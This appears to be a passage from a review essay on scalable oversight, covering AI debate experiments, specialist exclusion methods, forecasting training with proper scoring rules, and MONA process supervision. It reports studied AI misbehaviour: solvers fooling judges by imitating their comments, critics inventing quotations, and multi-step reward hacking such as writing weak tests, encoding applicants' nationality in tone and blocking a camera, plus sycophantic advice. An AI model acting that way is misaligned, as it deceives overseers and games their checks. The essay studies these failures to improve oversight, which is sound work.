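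The debate group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. If the debates had only made people doubt their beliefs and guess, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, about half of the improvement. The group also had only about 90 people, so 57.6% on its own isn't clearly better than guessing. But when Carro and colleagues included people who had read a debate before a group discussion, 61.3% were right. That result is much harder to explain by chance, so people do seem to have learned something from the debates.

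The votes in the last two rows come from a reanalysis of the same answers and count groups rather than individuals. Weighting by confidence probably helped because confidence was somewhat related to accuracy. Among participants who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74.0% were right. Discussion didn't help, as accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after participants had discussed it. A laboratory could therefore collect separate verdicts and combine them, which is also cheaper than holding meetings.

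These results are more encouraging than those of Recchia and colleagues, who found that seeing arguments for both answers didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. The results may differ partly because many of Carro's participants began with a false belief that a few facts could correct, such as the belief that supersonic airliners never existed.

AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models probably knew most of the facts already. Developers who use AI judges because people are too slow can't assume that a protocol that helps people will help the models.

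The questions were also simple compared with those in real research, and were hard only because participants didn't know the facts. No domain expert had checked the statements.

### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

Carro's debaters received no training to win. Debaters that do might learn to exploit a judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the effect of some likely tricks with 369 people, each of whom judged one of 68 AI-written debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In 64 of the debates, one side used one of four tricks:

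- building its case around information presented early on (anchoring)
- giving longer arguments
- committing logical fallacies
- using technical jargon

The side that used the trick was sometimes accusing the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so the study shows that the tricks worked as a group but not which ones worked.

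Liu and colleagues also had six AI models judge each manipulated debate first, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the trick and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of an average trick. But training a debater to win also selects for whatever works, so it might produce tricks at least this effective.

If the same shift applied to Carro's debates and only the dishonest side used tricks, accuracy would fall from 57.6% to 49%. That would undo about half of the improvement and leave judges no better than guessing. If both sides used tricks, the effects might roughly cancel out, but the judge would have more padding to read.

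Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order seems to be a bigger problem than the tricks, but the study used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. Showing each debate to different judges in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, is an easy way to deal with this problem.

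Recognising the trick may have helped. The 88 people who correctly identified which side was using a trick agreed with that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Telling judges to look for evidence they can check might help, but the gap may also arise because better judges look for such evidence anyway.

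### Training models to debate

Debate was meant as a training method, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried it at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model wrote a solution, then acted as a critic and argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

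They compared this with two other ways of training. In one, the judge saw the solution without a critique. In the other, a program rewarded solutions whose final answer was right, which showed how well the model could do with perfect feedback. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers. The share of the gap that debate recovered was:

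(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%

This formula comes from weak-to-strong generalisation, but here the model trained without a critic replaces the teacher. The 45% represents an improvement of only about two percentage points.

The more important difference came after the peak. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. It wrote comments made to look like the judge's, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. In science, nobody would have the true answers needed to tell when to stop training, so preventing this decline matters much more than two points.

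Debate worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, and the judge, which favoured length, ruled against almost every solution. The solver had nothing to learn from because right and wrong solutions both lost. Penalising critiques that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words fixed this. But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, and such errors are common in science. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

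In a further test, the researchers trained the critic with the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was much slower to learn how to convince the judge. This points to a different obstacle for debate, which needs a critic that can both recognize the right answer and get a weaker judge to accept it.

A weaker judge did benefit from an extra round in which the solver replied to the critic. But with that judge, critics still invented quotations and put their accusations in bold or capitals.

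### When a single critique is enough

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate improves a judge's verdicts without any training. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. For comparison, the same judge saw the proposer argue for its answer with no critic. The proposer always chose its own answer, which makes this a fairer comparison than one with a consultant who has to defend a false answer.

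The score in the table gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done some of its own checking.

| Task | Debater and judge | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
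| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but was still significant. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The study also can't show whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more, because the two always appeared together.

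Most of the improvement came from the critic's first message. Judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. So for checking finished work, the useful part of debate is largely the AI critique that code reviewers already use. The critique mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. On programming problems, a second model independently arguing for its own answer helped judges less than a critic did.

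Further rounds could still help in training, as they did for Kenton's weaker judge. If each evasion gets a good reply, the solver may learn not to evade.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Expert help relies instead on the possibility that somebody knows part of the answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, no specialist can solve the whole problem, but each can say whether the answer lies in their own field. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't the heart. These exclusions are enough to estimate a model's accuracy, even if nobody knows the right answers.

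Suppose each question has four options. For each question, the researchers choose one option at random and ask the specialist responsible for it whether it is right. Consider the questions where the specialist rules it out:

1. If the model's answer is right, it can't be the excluded option.
2. If the model's answer is wrong, it is one of three wrong options. The excluded option is equally likely to be any of the three, so the two match one time in three.
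3. The model therefore picks the excluded option in one third of the cases where it is wrong.

If the model picks the excluded option 10% of the time, it must be wrong three times as often, or 30% of the time. It is therefore 70% accurate. In general, with K options:

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of answers that match the excluded option

An exclusion gives less information than a full answer, so researchers need about 390 exclusions to estimate this model's accuracy as precisely as they could with 100 full answers. The paper also used the exclusions to improve AI systems automatically, and the resulting systems beat several that people had designed by hand.

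The method is sensitive to specialists' mistakes. If 5% of the exclusions wrongly ruled out the right answer, the 70% accurate model would choose the excluded option in 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 70% = 13% of cases, and the formula would give an accuracy of 61%. The paper's experiments don't show how often real specialists would make such mistakes, because the researchers generated the exclusions from benchmarks with known answers.

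New scientific questions also rarely come with four options, one of which is right. If the truth isn't on the list, specialists should rule out every option, and a model's answer would match the excluded one a quarter of the time. The formula would then give 25% accuracy for a model that was always wrong. Since the formula gives only an average, a scientist can't use it to decide whether to believe a particular result. It is probably most useful for choosing between models on problems where people can list the possibilities, such as diagnosis or finding which part of a machine has failed.

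### Letting the experts agree first

Another way to use partial expertise is to have the experts work out their differences before anyone judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from mediation. Two AI consultants who gave different answers look for the *crux*, the point that explains why they disagree. They discuss the evidence, and either can adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then gives the verdict.

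With this method, the judges were right 62.1% of the time on hard multiple-choice questions, mostly from science, where one consultant was right and the other wrong. They were right 49.2% of the time after a debate in which neither side could change its mind, and 57.0% of the time after reading independent arguments from the two consultants, with no discussion.

But the judges contributed little. In the reported cases where the consultants agreed, the judge accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time, so accuracy depended on whether the better-informed consultant persuaded the other. The stronger consultant in each pair was right 64.6% of the time by itself. Trusting that model would therefore have worked slightly better than the whole procedure, though somebody would have to know which model was stronger.

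Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which both consultants settle on the wrong answer. Two copies of one model with the same blind spot could do this every time, and a judge who accepts any agreement wouldn't notice. The method is a good way to get better answers from cooperative models, whereas debate is meant to work even with uncooperative ones. The two could be combined by having the consultants first discuss the question to find the crux, then argue only that point before the judge.

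### From quizzes and puzzles to new science

Researchers in all these experiments needed known answers to score the judges, which limited the tasks they could use. In the code and logic tasks, a judge could often confirm an objection without outside help, by working through a counterexample or trying a rule on another grid. Some errors in science can be checked in the same way. A paper may cite a study that found the opposite, use the wrong statistical test or, as in the battery test, leave most temperatures unrecorded. Debate should help outsiders with such errors because they only have to check what the critic points to.

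Debate is less likely to help when all the evidence is already available and experts disagree about how much weight to give it. Two debaters could argue at length about whether a result in mice will hold in people without ever reaching a fact that the judge can look up. The judge would then have to decide based on which case sounded better, and the tricks in Liu's study would do the most damage in that situation. Often only another experiment can settle the question, though a debate could still help identify which one to run.

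Elasky's first condition is also hard to confirm in a new field, because showing that a critic is better than the judge requires known answers to check both against. Researchers could test both on older questions from the same field, but the critic's advantage might not extend to problems that nobody has solved.

Barnes and Christiano's work on physics, which is where people discovered obfuscated arguments, is still the closest test of difficult scientific reasoning with debaters who were trying to win. Of the newer studies, Carro's used human judges and scientific topics, but its debaters hadn't trained to win. Kenton's debaters had, but they argued about mathematics before an AI judge. None of these studies had people judge trained debaters on a scientific argument with a deeply buried flaw.

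Researchers could run that experiment with recent findings that later work has confirmed or overturned, as long as the debaters' training data ends before the later work appeared. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, since they are the most likely to do this job in practice. Some would see a full debate and others a single critique. If the judges who saw the full debate did no better, laboratories could check finished work with a single critique, which takes less effort, and keep debate for training.

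## Whether measured outcomes or approved reasoning can train strategic advice

The facts that would settle a strategic question often don't exist yet, so a debate judge can't look them up like a temperature in a test log. Developers who want good strategic advice from a model can still reward predictions that later events prove right (outcome prediction) or reasoning that an overseer approves of now (process supervision). The forecast recommends both, but the two methods can favour different plans, because a plan can score well on a measured outcome and still make no sense to anyone who reads it.

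### How to score a probability

In outcome prediction, a model gives a probability for a question that will have a definite answer by a set date, such as whether a rival will cut its prices by June. The model sees only information from before a chosen day. Once the answer is known, the developer scores the forecast, often with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Tetlock's team used this score, where lower is better, for its long-range forecasts.

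The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose the rival has a 70% chance of cutting its prices:

- A forecaster who says 0.7 averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
- A forecaster who says 0.9 averages 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

In general, if the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, then

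average Brier score = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event, so the forecaster can improve the score only by bringing p closer to q. Some reasonable-looking scoring rules don't reward this. Suppose the score were the unsquared gap between the probability and the outcome. For an event with a 0.7 chance of happening, saying 0.7 would average 0.42, and saying 1 would average a better score, 0.30. A model trained on that rule would learn to report certainty about anything more likely than not.

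The *log score* is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster is wrong at 99% confidence instead of 90%, the Brier score rises only from 0.81 to 0.98, but the log penalty doubles.

### Training on events that are already over

Developers don't have to wait for each answer. They can use past events, as long as they hide everything published after the forecast date and the model's original training data ends before the event. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, did this with 5,120 questions about the news:

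1. They froze a collection of articles at a certain date and generated a yes-or-no question about something that would happen later.
2. A model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-32B, read material from before that date and made four separate forecasts.
3. Another model, which could read later news but not the forecasts, determined what had happened.
4. The researchers gave each forecast a log score, and training made the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely.

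They then tested the model on 293 questions people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, and it beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. On 500 generated questions, its score improved by about 19%.

The untrained model's score on the Metaculus questions was barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. A strong forecaster would have much less room to improve by 27%. Turtel and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the method, because they work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generates such training data. They have published the data and the trained model, so other researchers can check the result.

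In August the group, which now included Tetlock, studied whether the choice of scoring rule matters (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*). They trained copies of one model with five proper rules and tested them on 965 questions that resolved within 7 to 90 days. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The last column shows how often the model gave an event that happened a higher probability than one that didn't.

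| Rule used in training | What the rule emphasises | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Log | Confident mistakes | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | The whole range | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | The whole range | 0.168 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | Forecasts of unlikely events | 0.168 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
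| Beta(8,8) | Forecasts near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small differences between rules may be chance. The contrast between the last two columns matters more for advice. Training with the log or Brier score cut the calibration error by about half or more but hardly improved the ranking. A board choosing between two acquisitions mainly needs to know which is more likely to succeed. If an adviser's calibration improved but its ranking didn't, its stated confidence would be more accurate, but it would usually still recommend the same acquisition.

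*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find its own evidence as well as make forecasts. The model searched news archives and forecast each of 1,028 events, mostly at several dates before the answer was known. On later events, its first choice was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%, and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These Brier scores add up the errors on every possible answer, so they aren't comparable with the ones above. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668. Even the best version was less accurate than the crowd's forecasts.

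To find out where the gain came from, the researchers gave different models the same sets of articles. Articles found by the trained model improved every model's score by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. So training had made the model somewhat better at finding evidence and much better at turning evidence into a probability.

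Ye and colleagues also show that training can distort a model's probabilities even when the scoring rule is proper. A common training method divides each reward by how much the rewards vary within a group of attempts. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the scores vary twice as much when it doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the variation halves the weight of the cases where it doesn't happen, from 0.3 to 0.15, so the model drifts towards 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.15), or about 82%. In their experiments, leaving out the division gave better probabilities, but the model's first choices were about equally accurate either way, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would miss the problem.

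### How AI forecasters compare with people

AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In the spring edition, an AI system came third behind two people, as the blogger Scott Alexander noted in July in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September, AI systems took the top two places, the first win for an AI, as the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

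De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, while the summer Cup was still running, that the best language models were now close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, de Neufville had argued that the models couldn't compete. De Neufville works with Preseen, the company whose system came third in the spring.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead fell from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, finishing 12 points behind the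 professionals.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its benchmark comparing AI systems with elite human forecasters.

For strategic advice, the low price of AI forecasts may matter as much as their accuracy. Alexander points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. With AI, a company could ask a hundred questions about one decision, such as whether a supplier will fail or a regulator will object. The answers would be about as good as the best human forecasters would give, though the company would still have to decide what to do.

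### Picking ventures before the results were in

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested forecasts closer to a business decision. They chose 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and collected all the forecasts from models and people before the campaigns closed, so neither could have known the results.

The models and the human judges read the same anonymous project summaries, each about 500 words long. Each model made 870 comparisons, seeing every pair of projects in both orders and judging which project would raise more money. A group of 346 people with management experience divided the same comparisons among themselves. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without digital help.

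| Forecaster | Correlation between predicted and actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The gap between the best model and the best investor just missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). The study also compared about 20 models with only three investors, so the models had more chances to produce a lucky top score. But several GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, which luck is unlikely to explain. When the researchers repeated the models' test on 26 other projects, the correlations were slightly lower, and mostly the same models did well.

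Which forecaster looks best depends on the decision. The managers' top five projects captured 85% of the money raised by the five most successful projects, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. The managers did little better than chance at ordering most pairs of projects, but they ranked some of the biggest successes near the top. This result depends on very few projects, since one project raised over a third of all the money.

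The tournament is far from real strategic advice. The campaigns closed within weeks, and backers' pledges are not profit. No rival reacted to the forecasts. The models chose between plans written by other people and didn't have to invent a plan or carry one out. Csaszar and colleagues call their setting a "fruit fly" because it is convenient to study. According to a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, earlier forecasting competitions in finance had also shown that accurate predictions are not the same as profitable decisions.

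### Rewarding the steps

Process supervision grades each step of a model's reasoning, because bad reasoning can still produce a good result. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. Grading only the answer would reward this method, while marking each step would catch the error. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI studied process supervision for mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

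A grader can check a step in a proof as soon as it is written. Whether a step in a business plan, such as buying a supplier, is good depends on its consequences, so an overseer who approves it has to predict them.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method around that foresight at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to take a step if it leads to high rewards later. In MONA, nothing that happens later affects the reward for a step:

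- **Ordinary training:** reward for this step + later rewards
- **MONA:** reward for this step + overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later

The aim is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model takes a harmless-looking step now because it makes cheating possible later. The researchers tested it in three settings, the first two with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash:

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
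|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests so simple that bad code passes | Write more varied tests and better code |
| Remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Hide the nationality in the wording and use it | Decide without using nationality |
| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera with one block, then push in both | Push in one block |

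In the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same feedback, so the difference in results came from whether later rewards counted. On the coding task, MONA earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The researchers built the loan task's data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to describe an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones, then based its decisions on that tone. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't flag this. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of punishing them, and the model still avoided mentioning it. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid such mentions before training.

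In one variation that is particularly relevant to strategic advice, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a measured result. They let a fixed copy of a model finish each loan application and rewarded the first step according to how the decision turned out, and the cheating came back. An overseer's approval therefore prevents this cheating only if it is based on how good the step seems, not on what it later led to.

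These were small tests with known forms of cheating, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. An adviser that flatters its client can win approval immediately, and this happens with business advice. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models with flawed instructions from managers and found that some challenged the instructions while others tended to go along. A flattered overseer would probably reward the models that went along.

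### One decision under both methods

Suppose a developer trains an AI adviser on business cases, including one about a gym chain that wants to grow. The adviser can start with one of three recommendations:

- **Online cancellation** makes it easy for members to leave, which helps persuade people to join.
- **Phone cancellation** looks like a sensible check against fraud. In its next step, the adviser can recommend generous free trials, which also look sensible. Together they trap people who forget to phone.
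- **Selling through landlords**, who would include gym membership in office rents, would work very well, but for reasons the overseer doesn't see.

The figures below are invented points. The developer measures revenue after one year because waiting longer would hold up training.

| First recommendation | Overseer's estimate of later usefulness | Reward from first-year revenue | Total in ordinary training | Real value over five years |
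|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online cancellation | 3 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Phone cancellation | 2 | 8 | 10 | −5 |
| Selling through landlords | 1 | 6 | 7 | 20 |

Ordinary training favours phone cancellation, which does serious harm after the first year. MONA favours online cancellation because it counts only the overseer's estimate. If the developer notices the harm and rules out phone cancellation, ordinary training switches to the landlord option, the best of the three. MONA stays with online cancellation, which is worth ten points less.

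Parts of this table support each side of the dispute. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA reduces performance. They discuss a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a mistake and only later saw that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. But the rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. A strange business plan that raises first-year revenue could be brilliant or could exploit a bad measure, and the overseer may not be able to tell which.

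The case against process supervision is stronger if overseers have little foresight. An overseer who judged plans as badly as the worst investor in the Kickstarter study would approve them almost at random. Even the best investor made Gemini's ranking worse: when Csaszar and colleagues combined the two rankings, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. In the camera task, MONA could still work with a noisy overseer if it counted rewards a few steps ahead, but that task used a grid with two blocks, which is much simpler than a market.

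A reward based on five-year value would also help, because ordinary training would then favour landlords even if nobody spotted the trap. But few training cases have reliable five-year results, and none show what the rejected plans would have earned.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because people can still notice most cheating and correct it before it does catastrophic harm. MONA's benefits grow as models get better at finding plans that people can't follow. For now, a gym chain probably only needs to watch cancellations and complaints.

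### Using a forecaster to advise the overseer

A developer can avoid much of this conflict by training one model to forecast and another to recommend. The danger comes from rewarding a model for the results of its own plans. The model in *Future-as-Label* couldn't raise its reward by influencing events, because the events were already over. An overseer could therefore consult a forecaster trained on outcomes before approving a step, and foresee more than they could alone.

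Farquhar and colleagues consider a similar arrangement, in which the overseer asks a prediction market or a research team how useful a step will be. They warn that this can bring the cheating back. On the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, but not explain why. The overseer would then approve the step without understanding it.

The same thing could happen at the gym chain. If the overseer asks only about first-year revenue, an excellent forecaster will recommend phone cancellation. If the overseer also asks about refunds, complaints and how many members will remain after three years, the forecasts will probably show the harm. Someone has to think of those questions and understand why a forecast is high before acting on it.

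The developer would also have to be careful about what data it uses to retrain the forecaster. If it used the measured results of the adviser's own plans, those results would gradually come to affect the adviser's rewards. Training the forecaster on other companies' past decisions would avoid most of this problem.

Forecasts about a company's own choices are harder than forecasts about outside events. The overseer needs to know what will happen *if* the chain sells through landlords. Alexander puts such conditional forecasts first among the challenges that remain for AI forecasters. They are also easy to misread. Suppose 80% of city-centre gyms and 30% of other gyms succeed, whether or not they sell through landlords, and only city-centre gyms have tried it. A forecaster could correctly learn that 80% of gyms that sell through landlords succeed, and would get a good Brier score for predicting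 it. But selling through landlords would have made no difference to those gyms, and it wouldn't help a suburban chain.

Another compromise is to count real rewards for a few steps and rely on approval for everything after that. The adviser might be rewarded for the next month's new members, but not for the year's revenue. In the camera task, counting more steps generally improved performance but also made cheating more likely. The developer would therefore need to know how soon a bad plan could raise the measured reward, which is hard to judge when nobody understands the plan.

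### Checks that don't need an outcome

An overseer can find some errors in a forecast immediately by checking whether the probabilities fit together. Suppose the adviser gives a 40% chance that a rival will cut its prices. It says the gym chain has a 30% chance of making a profit if the rival does so and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a profit must then be:

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80% = 60%

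If the adviser gives 75% when asked directly, at least one of its four numbers is wrong, and we can know this without waiting a year.

Correcting some inconsistencies guarantees a better (lower) Brier score. If a model assigns a 60% chance to a profit and a 60% chance to no profit, its two scores will add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever happens. Assigning 50% to both would reduce the total to 0.50. This improvement is small, and a model with some information about gyms could do far better.

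Other checks vary how the overseer asks a question. Csaszar and colleagues showed each pair of projects in both orders, because a model's choice might depend on which came first. The survey by Xu and colleagues includes evidence that some AI forecasters are sensitive to small changes in their input. An overseer could reword a memo, add an irrelevant detail or swap the names of two companies, and see whether the recommendation changes when it shouldn't.

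A check of this kind exposed the cheating on the loan task. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, the ordinary model's decisions changed. They knew which detail to change because they had designed the trap. An overseer of a real adviser would have to guess which details might matter.

Advice can be consistent and still be wrong. A model that predicts every merger will succeed could give probabilities that fit together. If a developer rewards consistency in training, the model could learn to make mistakes that are consistent with each other. Consistency checks are therefore better for rejecting advice than for confirming it. Checking the written reasoning doesn't solve this problem, since Xu and colleagues note that a coherent explanation may not be how the model reached its forecast.

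### From months to decades

None of these studies tested forecasts over decades. The questions in *Future-as-Label* ran for days to several weeks, and the August comparison went up to 90 days. The results of many strategic decisions, such as where to build a factory or whether to develop a new drug, take ten years or more to become clear.

Some of what the models learned could carry over. Training improved their calibration, even on questions from people not involved in the training, so they may have acquired a general habit of not claiming more than the evidence supports, which would be useful at any horizon. Multi-date training in *ALPHABET* also helped most on the forecasts made furthest from the answer, improving the Brier score by 0.072, compared with 0.017 for those made in the last three days, but the furthest group included any forecast made more than two weeks ahead.

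Training only on short-term questions could also teach a model harmful lessons. The model might learn to expect no change, which is often the best guess over a few weeks, without learning how small chances add up. If a law has a 1% chance of changing each month, a forecaster who always predicts no change will be right 99% of the time on one-month questions. Over 20 years, the law has a 1 − 0.99^240 chance of changing at least once, or about 91%.

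*The Economist* asked in September whether prediction has limits that neither people nor AI can cross, in an article that Jutarnji list reprinted as *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026). If such limits exist, they presumably matter more for questions that take decades to resolve. Even the best possible forecasting model could then be of little use for choosing a 20-year strategy.

Researchers could get some evidence sooner by training a model only on text from before, say, 1990 and asking it about the following 20 years. Turtel's method would work the same way, but with much less text to learn from. Researchers would also have to remove later editions, corrections and commentary that reveal what happened.

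Companies could meanwhile split a long decision into forecasts that resolve early. A drug developer could ask the adviser for the chances that a trial recruits enough patients this year, that the drug passes the trial next year, and that a rival gets there first. Scoring these forecasts would show fairly quickly whether the adviser understands the business, but not whether the company chose the right disease to work on. If the company rewarded the adviser for reaching the milestones, it could also repeat the gym chain's mistake with first-year revenue. Somebody would still have to judge the reasoning that connects the milestones to the final goal, with no more feedback than strategists have now.
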